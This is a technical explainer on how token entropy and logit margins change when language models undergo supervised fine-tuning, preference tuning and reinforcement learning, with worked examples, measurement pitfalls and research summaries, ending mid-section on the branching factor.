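# Changes in Token Entropy and Logit Margin After Post-Training of Language Models

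## Entropy, logit margin and how they are compared before and after training

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. To generate an answer, software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and repeats the step. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and logit margin measures how strongly it favors one token over another. Researchers use both to study how a model changes after its initial training, when developers turn a general predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions or solves mathematical problems.

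Each piece of text is a token, a word or part of one, and a modern model's vocabulary often holds more than 100,000 of them. At every position the model computes a raw score for each token, the token's logit. A function named the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Taking logarithms gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The last term is the same for every token at that position, so it cancels when one token's log-probability is subtracted from another's:

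log pᵢ − log pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The difference between two logits therefore equals the difference between the two log-probabilities. If the top token's logit is 1 higher than another token's, the top token is e times (about 2.7 times) as probable. A single logit can't be interpreted this way, because adding 10 to every logit doesn't change any of the probabilities.

### The stages of post-training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The result is called the base model, and all later training is called post-training. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) gives the SFT loss as the sum of −log p over the answer tokens, where p is the model's probability for each token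 given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. SFT is also called instruction tuning when the answers demonstrate how to follow instructions.

Preference tuning usually comes next. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt, and training favours the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, works directly on the probabilities the model gives the two answers. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and an automatic checker rewards the correct ones. In mathematics, for example, the checker can compare the final number in the model's answer with the known solution.

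Not every model goes through all of this. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the typical recipe for reasoning models as SFT followed directly by reinforcement learning. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, studied models for which reinforcement learning started from the base model itself. Papers also differ in what they call "base". The "base" checkpoints in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two Qwen2.5 Instruct models, all already instruction-tuned, so a change "from base" in that paper has a different starting point than one in the work of Meng and colleagues.

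### Entropy and three kinds of margin

Token-level entropy at one position is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the vocabulary size, when all tokens are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same entropy, so 0.83 nats corresponds to about 2.3 equally likely tokens.

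The top-two margin is the logit of the leading token minus the logit of the runner-up. It is never negative, and it is zero in a tie. The target margin is the logit of one named token minus the logit of another, such as "yes" minus "no". Its sign shows which of the two tokens the model gives a higher probability.

The answer margin compares whole answers. The log-probability of an answer y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens,

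log P(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

and the answer margin is log P(y | x) − log P(y′ | x) for two answers y and y′. Where both answers open with the same words, their terms cancel. At the first token where they part, the difference is an ordinary target margin. From then on the preceding text differs between the two answers, so the softmax totals no longer cancel and the answer margin stops being a simple difference of logits. Length matters too. Every further token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long answer tends to have a lower total than a short one even if each of its tokens is likely. Dividing by the number of tokens is a common correction, and Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Refinement Provenance Inference*, use such a per-token average.

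### A worked example with three tokens

Suppose a model has only three tokens to choose from after the words "The capital of Australia is". The first row of the table gives its starting logits, and each of the other rows shows those logits after one change.

| Change | Logits (Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne) | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Top-two margin | Target margin (Canberra − Sydney) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
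| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.83 | 1 | +1 |
| All logits doubled | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.44 | 2 | +2 |
| First two swapped | 1, 2, 0 | 0.24, 0.67, 0.09 | 0.83 | 1 | −1 |
| Third lowered | 2, 1, −3 | 0.73, 0.27, 0.005 | 0.61 | 1 | +1 |

Doubling the logits nearly halves the entropy and doubles both margins. People usually have this change in mind when they call a model more confident.

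The swap is a much bigger event for anyone who reads the output. Under greedy decoding, where the software always picks the most likely token, the answer goes from Canberra to Sydney. Yet entropy stays at 0.83 and the top-two margin stays at 1, because neither depends on which token is in front. Only the target margin registers the reversal. (Neither entropy nor the top-two margin depends on the truth either, which is why calibration, the match between confidence and correctness, needs measurements of its own.)

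In the last row, entropy falls by 0.22 nats even though Canberra, the top candidate, is still 2.7 times as probable as Sydney, the second. The whole fall comes from removing an unlikely third option. The effect can be larger in a real vocabulary, where thousands of unlikely tokens may together hold a noticeable share of the probability.

Entropy and logit margin therefore carry different information. Entropy can fall without the choice between the leading tokens becoming firmer, and that choice can change while entropy stays the same.

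### Measuring the whole shift

A researcher who wants one number for how far the probabilities have moved, in whatever way, can use a distance between the two distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of probability that has to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

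JS = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is also a popular measure of such shifts. Meng and colleagues prefer Jensen–Shannon divergence because it gives the same value whichever model comes first, stays defined when a token has zero probability in one of the models, and cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69 nats), which prevents a few extreme positions from dominating a total.

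In the three-token example, the doubling gives a total variation of 0.20 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.03. The swap leaves entropy unchanged but gives the largest values, 0.42 and 0.10. Lowering the third token gives 0.09 and 0.02. Both measures show the size of a shift but not its direction, so they can complement entropy and the margins but not replace them.

### Same text or own text

Entropy and logit margin are measured at each position in a text, so comparing them before and after training requires a text. There are two ways to get this text.

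In teacher forcing, the researcher feeds the same fixed text to both versions of the model and records their next-token probabilities at each position. Meng and colleagues used answers written by the model after reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues used the reference answers in a dataset, averaged the top-two margin over each answer, and subtracted the value after fine-tuning from the value before, so a negative result means the margin grew. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) uses the same design to compare models with compressed copies of themselves rather than with trained successors.

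The other way is to measure each version on the answer it generates itself. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, each model answers a set of benchmark questions by greedy decoding, with up to 128 tokens per answer, and each data point is the average entropy over one answer.

The measured change in entropy can depend on whether each version of a model is measured on its own output or both are measured on the same text. Suppose post-training changes only the first word of an answer, from "Well" to "Therefore", and both versions average 1.0 nat of entropy per token after "Well" and 0.2 nats after "Therefore". If each version is measured on its own output, average entropy drops from about 1.0 to about 0.2 nats. If both are measured on the same text, their entropy is identical after the first word. Real post-training can also leave most predictions nearly unchanged. Meng and colleagues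 compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, using answers to competition mathematics problems. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions was near zero at more than 83% of positions for a training recipe named DAPO, and at more than 98% for SimpleRL, which limits updates more tightly.

In own-text comparisons, the texts also differ in kind. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models generally wrote longer outputs than their base models, and that in story generation the base models often treated the prompt as a short passage to continue instead of a request. Longer outputs from base models tended to have lower entropy per token, while fine-tuned models tended to maintain theirs as outputs grew longer. An average over whole outputs therefore mixes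 a change in the model with a change in what it writes and at what length. A cap such as 128 tokens limits the length problem, but it leaves only the opening of a long mathematical solution. The entropy differences in *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* were modest for Llama and varied by model and benchmark, and the paper treats them as a side analysis.

Teacher forcing avoids this, but the choice of text still affects the comparison. The trained model tends to assign high probability to an answer it wrote itself, while the earlier version might have written something different and may look unusually uncertain on that answer. Meng and colleagues raise this about their own comparison with SFT. The positions that SFT had changed most were concentrated where the base model had high entropy, and they note that this may be partly because the base model is more uncertain on SFT answers.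 Text written by a base model can also distort the comparison. Felicio found that base models loop under greedy decoding, and scored them on real Wikipedia text instead. A loop is easy to predict, so it would make a base model look far more certain than it is on ordinary prose.

Teacher forcing is the better design for measuring how training changed the model's probabilities. Measuring each version on its own text describes what its users will encounter. Where possible, a study should score both versions on text from both, because a fall in entropy that appears on both sets of text is hard to attribute to the choice of text.

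### Traps in measurement

**Sampling settings.** Most software lets the user set a temperature T and divides every logit by T before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the logits, so the unchanged model would also produce the second row of the table above at that setting. Measuring one version at temperature 1 and the other at 0.5 would therefore show a large fall in entropy even without any training.

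Truncation has a similar effect. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, discards the rest and rescales. With p at 0.7, the first row of the table keeps two tokens and its entropy drops from 0.83 to 0.58, while the second row keeps one token and its entropy is zero. Meng and colleagues computed entropy from their estimates of the full distributions but took their main divergence figures from distributions truncated at 0.7. A token whose probability rises from 0.75 to 0.99 then counts as unchanged, because it is the only token kept both times. This could inflate the share of unchanged positions, but they still found sparse changes when they repeated the analysis with other thresholds and with estimated full distributions.

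Some authors also use "entropy" for the variety of the tokens in a finished text. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (2026) distinguishes this from the entropy of the softmax distribution, because the variety of a sampled text depends on the sampling procedure as well as the model.

Outside researchers often cannot see the probabilities of all tokens. For a set of documents generated with GPT-4o, *No Model Required* (2026) computed entropy from the 20 log-probabilities returned at each position, rescaling the probabilities to add up to one. This removes the hidden tokens' contribution to the entropy. If only the top two tokens in the worked example were visible, the first and last rows would both become 0.73 and 0.27, and both would have an entropy of 0.58 instead of 0.83 and 0.61. The top-two margin does not change, because rescaling multiplies both probabilities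 by the same factor. A target margin can be computed only if both named tokens are among those returned.

It helps to group the probability outside the top tokens into one category instead of dropping it. Felicio used the top 64 tokens plus one such category. The full vocabulary gave a KL divergence 1.003 times as large at the median, and a total variation 1.001 times as large. These figures are for divergences between similar models, so they do not guarantee that entropy estimates are as accurate.

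Rounding can hide small logit margins. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that stores only 7 bits of each number's fraction. Between 16 and 32 it can represent only multiples of 0.125, and between 32 and 64 only multiples of 0.25, so two logits that differ by 0.03 can round to the same value. Felicio found exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps, and at up to 6.21% for some combinations of model and text. Felicio recomputed the final layer in 32-bit precision before analysing margins.

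Rounding also makes the margin depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers. A different order can change the last digits of a sum, and the order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many prompts they process together. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two bfloat16 runs of the same model on the same question. In one run, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, a margin of about 0.125, which is a single rounding step for logits between 16 and 32. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, in effect a tie, and the two answers differed from that word on.

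Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this rounding noise in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran the same sequences alone and in a batch of 32, and recorded how much the margin between the top two logits changed at 32,640 positions. In bfloat16, the margin changed at about half of the positions, and by 0.375 or more at one in a thousand. In 32-bit precision, the change at one position in a thousand was 0.000055 or more. The results come from one small model on one type of processor, but they suggest that a bfloat16 margin change of 0.1 at a single position may be only rounding error.

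The noise also depended on the length of the text. In a test of the model's instruction-tuned version, it was absent at 512 tokens for every batch size tried, but at 384 tokens it affected over half of positions in batches of 8 and 16. This is another reason to give both versions the same text in the same batches. Both should also run on the same software, since *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites work in which two inference engines with identical weights produced different token probabilities.

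Numerical noise from the choice of number format usually doesn't change the output when the margin is large. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the median top-two margin was 0.0 for prompts whose output differed between number formats and 2.69 for prompts whose output agreed.

The model is nearly certain of most tokens in an answer, such as the second half of a word or the digits of a number it is copying. These tokens pull average entropy towards zero and make changes at other positions hard to see. If two positions in a hundred each lose one nat and the rest don't change, the average falls by 0.02 nats, the same as if all hundred had each lost 0.02 nats.

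The average top-two margin is distorted in the opposite direction, because near-certain positions have the largest margins. A rise from 12 to 14 at such a position adds as much to the average as a rise from 0 to 2 at a tie. The first has almost no effect on the probabilities, while the second changes the split between the two tokens from even to 88% and 12%. Yin and colleagues add quantiles of the per-token log-probabilities to their averages so that the few hard tokens remain visible. Quantiles are also useful for entropy and margins, but a histogram over positions is better.

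## How one training update changes entropy and margin

Training consists of many small updates, and each one shifts the model's logits. Whether an update lowers entropy or widens the margin depends on which token it makes more likely and how probable that token already was. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on entropy, starting with a change to a single logit. The effect on the margin follows from the same single-logit change.

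The three-token model from earlier completes "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra (probability 0.665), Sydney (0.245) or Melbourne (0.090). Its entropy is 0.83 nats, and the logit margin between Canberra and Sydney is 1.

### Raising one logit

Suppose an update raises the logit of token k by a small amount ε and leaves the other logits alone. To first order, the softmax turns this into

δpₖ = ε pₖ(1 − pₖ), and δpᵢ = −ε pᵢpₖ for every other token i

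Every other token loses the same fraction of its probability, so the ratios among them stay the same. A small change in the probabilities changes entropy by −Σᵢ (1 + log pᵢ) δpᵢ. The 1 drops out because the changes in probability add up to zero, and substituting the two expressions above gives

δH = −ε pₖ(H + log pₖ)

The sign depends on the bracket, which is positive when pₖ is greater than e^(−H). Entropy is the average of −log p, which measures how surprising a token is, so raising a token's logit lowers entropy only if that token is less surprising than average.

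In the example, e^(−H) is 0.435, and only Canberra's probability is above it. Raising Canberra's logit by ε lowers entropy by about 0.28ε, while raising Sydney's or Melbourne's by the same amount increases entropy by about 0.14ε. The threshold e^(−H) varies with the position in the text. Where entropy is 3 nats, the threshold is 0.05, so rewarding a token with a probability of 6% lowers entropy.

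### A full gradient step

A real update doesn't move one logit alone. When training raises log pₖ by following its gradient, it changes all the logits at that position. The derivative of log pₖ with respect to logit i is 1 − pₖ if i is the chosen token and −pᵢ otherwise, so the step is

δz = α(eₖ − p)

Here p is the list of probabilities, eₖ is a list with 1 for the chosen token k and 0 for every other token, and α is the step size. The chosen token's logit rises by α(1 − pₖ), and every other logit falls by α times its token's probability.

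In SFT, α is positive and token k is the next token of the given answer. In reinforcement learning, α can have either sign. Wang and colleagues work with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage A, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The step size is then α = ηrA, where η is the learning rate and r is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the time of sampling. The update therefore rewards tokens in better-than-average answers (α > 0) and penalises tokens in worse-than-average ones (α < 0).

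To get the entropy change, define a score for each token, Sᵢ = pᵢ(H + log pᵢ). From the single-logit result, each logit change δzᵢ contributes −Sᵢδzᵢ to entropy. Adding up the contributions of the full step gives

δH = −α(Sₖ − E[S]), where E[S] = Σᵢ pᵢSᵢ

A reward now lowers entropy only if the token's score is above the average score E[S], which is 0.141 in the example.

The two rules can give opposite results. With probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the runner-up is above the e^(−H) threshold of 0.425, so raising its logit alone would lower entropy. But its score of 0.026 is below the average of 0.047, so a full gradient step that rewards it raises entropy by about 0.02α. The full step also lowers the leader's logit, which brings the two tokens' probabilities closer together. The e^(−H) threshold is therefore only a rule of thumb for real updates.

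### The change in margin

The margin between two tokens is the difference between their logits, so its change is the difference between their entries in δz. Suppose the leader has probability p₁ and the runner-up has probability p₂. Rewarding the leader raises its logit by α(1 − p₁) and lowers the runner-up's by αp₂, which widens the top-two margin by α(1 − p₁ + p₂). Rewarding the runner-up narrows the margin by α(1 + p₁ − p₂). Rewarding any other token lowers both logits, but lowers the leader's more, so the margin narrows by α(p₁ − p₂).

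| Rewarded token | Probability | Score S | Change in entropy | Change in top-two margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.665 | 0.283 | −0.14α | +0.58α |
| Sydney | 0.245 | −0.141 | +0.28α | −1.42α |
| Melbourne | 0.090 | −0.142 | +0.28α | −0.42α |

Penalising a token reverses both signs in its row.

Rewarding Sydney once narrows the margin about two and a half times as much as rewarding Canberra once widens it. This asymmetry grows with the leader's probability, p₁. When p₁ is close to 1, rewarding the leader again widens the margin by almost nothing, while rewarding the runner-up narrows it by almost 2α. Rewarding Sydney and rewarding Melbourne have nearly the same effect on entropy, but rewarding Sydney narrows the margin more than three times as much.

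### Pushing down an unlikely token

Penalising Melbourne by |α| reverses the sign of the step, so every other token's logit rises in proportion to its probability. Canberra's logit rises by 0.665|α| and Sydney's by 0.245|α|, which widens the margin between them by about 0.42|α|, although the update targets neither token. Entropy falls by about 0.28|α|.

A large step, |α| = 1, makes the result easier to see. Melbourne's probability falls from 0.09 to 0.02, Canberra's rises from 0.67 to 0.79, and Sydney's also falls, from 0.24 to 0.19. Ren and Sutherland (2024) named this the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Pushing down an unlikely output moves probability to the output that was already most likely, and often lowers the probability of all the others.

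The formulas show when it happens. If a step penalises token k, the log-probability of another token j changes by

|α|(pⱼ + pₖ − Σᵢ pᵢ²)

so token j gains only if its probability plus that of the penalised token exceeds the sum of squared probabilities. That sum is 0.51 in the example. Canberra and Melbourne together have 0.76, so Canberra gains, while Sydney and Melbourne together have 0.33, so Sydney loses. The sum of squares can never exceed the largest probability, which is why the favourite among the remaining tokens never loses. Ren and Sutherland prove this gain for a simple softmax classifier, and they also find that squeezing is stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the penalised output is less likely. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, penalising the last token lowers the runner-up's log-probability by 0.72|α|.

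*SPS* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to growth in the softmax denominator, which lowers the probability of nearly every token. In the example, the logarithm of the denominator rises by 0.42|α|. Canberra's logit rises by more than that and Sydney's by less.

Squeezing doesn't occur if only the unlikely token's logit falls. Canberra and Sydney would then both gain probability, and the margin between them would stay at 1. Squeezing also doesn't occur when the penalised token is the most likely one. Penalising Canberra raises the probabilities of both Sydney and Melbourne and increases entropy by 0.14|α|. Penalising a model's likely mistakes therefore has a very different effect from penalising answers it would hardly ever write.

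### Why DPO can lower both answers in a pair

DPO compares the model with a frozen reference copy, usually the model after SFT. Its loss depends only on how much the margin of the preferred answer y⁺ over the rejected answer y⁻ exceeds the reference model's margin, so the loss can fall without y⁺ becoming more likely.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, to which the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. In the data, the first answer is preferred and the second is rejected. A model that assigns 0.2, 0 and 0.8 has a DPO loss of zero because the rejected answer's probability is zero, even though the preferred answer's probability has fallen from 0.3 to 0.2.

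This example shows that DPO permits such an outcome, but not that gradient descent would reach it. Gradient descent would not reach it if each logit could move freely. DPO raises the preferred answer and lowers the rejected one with equal weight, so at a single position the −p terms of the two steps cancel, leaving δz = α(e₊ − e₋). With Sydney preferred to Melbourne, this update would raise Sydney's log-probability by about 0.85α.

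After the first token where two real answers differ, the two pushes act on different distributions, and the model's shared parameters carry each push over to the other answer. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. A DPO step moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, which has these first-order effects:

- log P(y⁺) changes by α(|g⁺|² − g⁺·g⁻)
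- log P(y⁻) changes by α(g⁺·g⁻ − |g⁻|²)
- the answer margin changes by α|g⁺ − g⁻|²

The update can't reduce the answer margin, but it lowers the preferred answer's probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than |g⁺|². Suppose g⁺ has length 1, g⁻ has length 2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.6α and the rejected answer's falls by 2.4α, so the answer margin grows by 1.8α. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) similarly proves that, in reinforcement learning, a single update makes every sampled answer less likely, including the correct ones, if all sampled answers have similar gradients and those of the wrong answers are large enough.

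Squeezing helps explain where the lost probability goes. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 preference pairs, and tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the preferred answers, the rejected answers and rephrasings of both all became less likely, although the rejected answers fell faster. Meanwhile, the total log-probability of the most likely token at each position of the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the data). SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90. Under DPO, probability had moved to tokens that were already most likely, which were not necessarily the tokens of the preferred answer.

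Yin, Ni and colleagues found the same pattern in three small coding models. During DPO, the preferred and rejected answers both became less likely, while the most likely output became more likely. The preferred answer lost probability even when SFT came first.

Ren and Sutherland also tested the explanation by changing the training procedure. If squeezing comes from pushing down unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely beforehand should reduce it. They ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then ordinary DPO. The other answers lost probability more slowly than under the usual procedure, and the most likely tokens gained it more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, answers from the modified procedure beat those from the usual one 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, they won 60% after four epochs. The change in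 the learning curves is better evidence for squeezing than the win rates, which depend on the judge and fell again by the sixth epoch.

DPO weights each pair's gradient by β(1 − a), where β is a constant and a rises towards 1 as the answer margin grows relative to the reference model. The weight therefore shrinks as the model learns to separate the two answers. But at the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so a is 0.5 for every pair, however unlikely the rejected answer already is. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, attributes squeezing to these already unlikely answers, or "easy negatives", and finds that the weight often doesn't reduce their gradients enough.

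Squeezing may also occur in reinforcement learning. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, and Huo and colleagues argue that squeezing can trigger entropy collapse there. Huo and colleagues' preliminary experiments measured accuracy and the share of problems solved within 128 attempts, so they provide more evidence about the supposed consequence of squeezing than about the movement of probability itself. GRPO penalises only tokens that the model has sampled, and it rarely samples any one unlikely token. But a large vocabulary has many unlikely tokens, and a long answer gives the model many chances to sample one.

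### Why entropy collapse needs a link to reward

If a model samples its own tokens and training rewards all of them equally, without checking the answers, the average change in both entropy and margin is zero to first order. The model samples token k with probability pₖ, so the average of eₖ over many samples is p, and the average step is α(p − p) = 0. Each reward for Canberra lowers entropy a little, but these rewards are frequent enough to offset the larger increases from the rarer rewards for the other cities. Multiplying each entropy change in the table by the token's probability gives −0.094, +0.069 and +0.025, which add up to zero.

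Wang and colleagues found that during GRPO training, the average of Sₖ − E[S] over the tokens in a batch was close to zero and three orders of magnitude smaller than the average of Sₖ alone.

A systematic fall in entropy therefore requires rewards to favour some tokens over others. For any small change in the logits,

δH = −Cov(log p, δz)

where the covariance is an average over tokens weighted by their probabilities. Entropy falls if the logits that rise tend to belong to tokens that were already likely. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, proposed this account of entropy collapse. *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives it step by step and substitutes the ordinary policy-gradient update, in which a token's logit changes on average by ηpA when the advantages average zero. The result is δH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pA). *Token-Level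 Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a variant named the natural policy gradient, in which the logit change is proportional to A alone. In that version a positive covariance between log-probability and advantage lowers entropy and a negative one raises it.

The score formula of Wang and colleagues gives the same average as the ordinary policy-gradient version. With the reward minus its average as the advantage, entropy falls by about 0.094η in expectation if a checker accepts only Canberra. It rises by 0.069η if the checker accepts only Sydney and by 0.025η if it accepts only Melbourne. The three models start with the same entropy, so the direction of the change depends only on which answer is right.

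In practice, likely answers are right more often than unlikely ones. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, which would explain why entropy kept falling. Wang and colleagues suggest that models tend to earn rewards with "safe" tokens of relatively high probability, while exploratory tokens more often lead to wrong answers. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, points out that the process can also reinforce itself, because each update samples from a distribution that earlier updates have already narrowed. The paper also states that online policy gradients can't raise entropy without an explicit bonus for it. That is too strong as a general rule, since rewarding Sydney raises entropy in the example.

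The evidence for the covariance account is mixed. Cui and colleagues report that the covariance closely matches the measured changes in entropy, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally weak rank correlations between the two over several training runs. It suggests that the optimizer explains the weak correlations. The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but practical training uses optimizers that rescale the gradient, so the logits don't change exactly as they do in the derivation.

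Wang and colleagues ran a more informative test of the direction of the effect. While training Qwen2.5 Instruct models, they kept only the updates from tokens with a positive score S, or only those from tokens with a negative score. In rewarded answers, keeping the positive-score tokens lowered entropy and keeping the negative-score tokens raised it. The pattern reversed in penalised answers, as the formula predicts. They used Adam, an optimizer that rescales gradients, so the direction of the effect apparently holds despite this rescaling, even if the size of the change at each step is hard to predict.

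### When the target is a token the model considers unlikely

SFT differs from reinforcement learning because someone else chose the tokens. If the training answers continue a given text with frequencies q, the average SFT step is α(q − p) instead of zero, and it pulls the model's probabilities towards those in the data. *ENVS* writes the average loss as

H(q) + KL(q‖p)

The first term is the entropy of the data, which training cannot reduce, and the second reaches zero when p equals q. SFT can therefore raise entropy where the data are more varied than the model's predictions. If the data named the three cities equally often, the first step would raise entropy by about 0.14α. But many datasets contain only one answer to each prompt, so at most positions q puts all its probability on one token and has zero entropy. Fitting such data exactly would reduce the model's entropy at those positions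 to zero as well.

The tokens in SFT data also tend to be less likely under the model than the tokens it samples itself. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an average probability of 71% for dataset tokens and 76% for the model's own samples. The average gap is modest, but a small group of dataset tokens could still have very low probabilities.

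In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted the entropy and probability of tokens in SFT data and in the model's own answers. The SFT data had a distinct cluster of tokens where both were low, meaning that the model was nearly certain of one token but the data contained another. They call these tokens "confident conflicts". In their illustration, the model expects "ball" but the training answer has "truncated icosahedron".

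Suppose the model gives "ball" a probability of 0.97, another word 0.02 and the target 0.01. One SFT step narrows the logit gap between "ball" and the target by 1.96α, close to the maximum of 2α, and raises entropy by about 0.16α. If the target and 99 other tokens each have a probability of 0.01 instead, the target gains only α on each of the others. The target's own logit rises by 0.99α in both cases, because that part of the step depends only on the target's probability. But a confident conflict concentrates the downward push on one high-probability token instead of spreading it over many.

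Diao and colleagues argue that these updates overwrite general abilities and so cause much of the forgetting seen after SFT. When they removed the loss on tokens in the bottom 15% for both entropy and probability, forgetting on their benchmarks nearly disappeared. They also tried a softer method that multiplies each token's loss by its normalised entropy. In the clearest comparison, they trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 19,000 mathematics answers written by a larger model. Ordinary SFT raised the average mathematics score from 43.8 to 66.5 but lowered the average on three general benchmarks by 3.2 points. The weighted version reached 65.5 in mathematics, with a drop of 1.1 points on the general benchmarks. With GLM4-9B, weighting reduced the drop only from 6.0 to 3.9 points, so something other than these conflicts may also have contributed to the forgetting.

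A low probability alone doesn't show whether the target is a mistake. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, distinguish a learnable gap, where the data contain something the model hasn't yet learned, from a conflict with noisy or unsuitable data. The standard SFT loss doesn't separate the two, because its gradient on the target's logit has size 1 − p in both. They propose multiplying this error by a gate that depends on the model's certainty. The gate leaves updates nearly unchanged where the model is uncertain, and shrinks the updates from unlikely targets where it is confident.

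*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach, keeping a strong emphasis on low-entropy positions and reducing the weight of uncertain ones, where many tokens would do equally well. Low entropy often occurs where syntax or a fixed format leaves little choice, and a wrong token there can be a serious error. Which approach works better probably depends on the data. If the model is confidently wrong and the data are right, suppressing the update where they disagree removes the correction that training was supposed to make.

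### Limits of the formulas

The entropy formulas are first-order, so they are accurate only for small steps. For a step that rewards Sydney with α = 1, the formula gives an entropy increase of 0.28 nats, but the true increase is 0.08. Sydney overtakes Canberra partway through the step, and raising Sydney after that makes the distribution less even. The margin formula gives a change of −1.42, which takes the margin from 1 to −0.42. That is correct for the target margin of Canberra over Sydney, but the top-two margin can't be negative and ends at +0.42, with Sydney as the top token.

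One update can change a logit by much more than the learning rate, because the learning rate applies to the model's parameters and a logit depends on a very large number of them. A small learning rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the first-order approximation is accurate, although Wang, Xie and colleagues consider the approximation accurate in practice because learning rates are around one in a million.

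The assumption that logits move freely is a more serious limitation. In a real model, the same parameters produce the logits at every position of every text, so an update on one answer also changes predictions elsewhere. Ren and Sutherland include this effect in their calculation. The change at one position is the product of three factors: the current probabilities there, the gradient of the loss at the training position, and a term for how strongly the parameters couple the two positions. In the free-logit formulas, the coupling between different contexts is zero.

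Ren and Sutherland's SFT experiments show that the coupling is not negligible. Training on the preferred answers at first also made rephrasings and even the rejected answers more likely, but their probabilities later began to fall. Randomly shuffled versions of the preferred answers became less likely from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions became steadily more likely even after the wrong prompt, which Ren and Sutherland suggest explains some hallucinations. Entropy and margin can therefore change at positions that no training example covers, and the formulas for a single position don't give the direction of those changes.

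Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no rigorous theory of this interference. They argue that with small learning rates the effects of individual tokens are mostly additive, and their interventions support this for entropy averaged over a batch. Those averages don't show that the formulas predict the change at any particular position.

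## What instruction tuning and preference tuning do to entropy

Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning usually leave a model with lower token-level entropy than its base model, and the drop is often largest at the start of an answer. A single update can raise or lower entropy, so the overall change depends on the training data and varies a lot between models.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It uses a measure called the branching factor to compare base and post-trained versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and several other open models.

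### The branching factor

Each token a model picks leads to a new set of possible next tokens, so its possible answers form a tree. The branching factor is the number of branches per step in a perfectly regular tree with the same total entropy. If the answers Y to a prompt x have N tokens and a total entropy of H(Y | x), then

B = exp(H(Y | x) / N)

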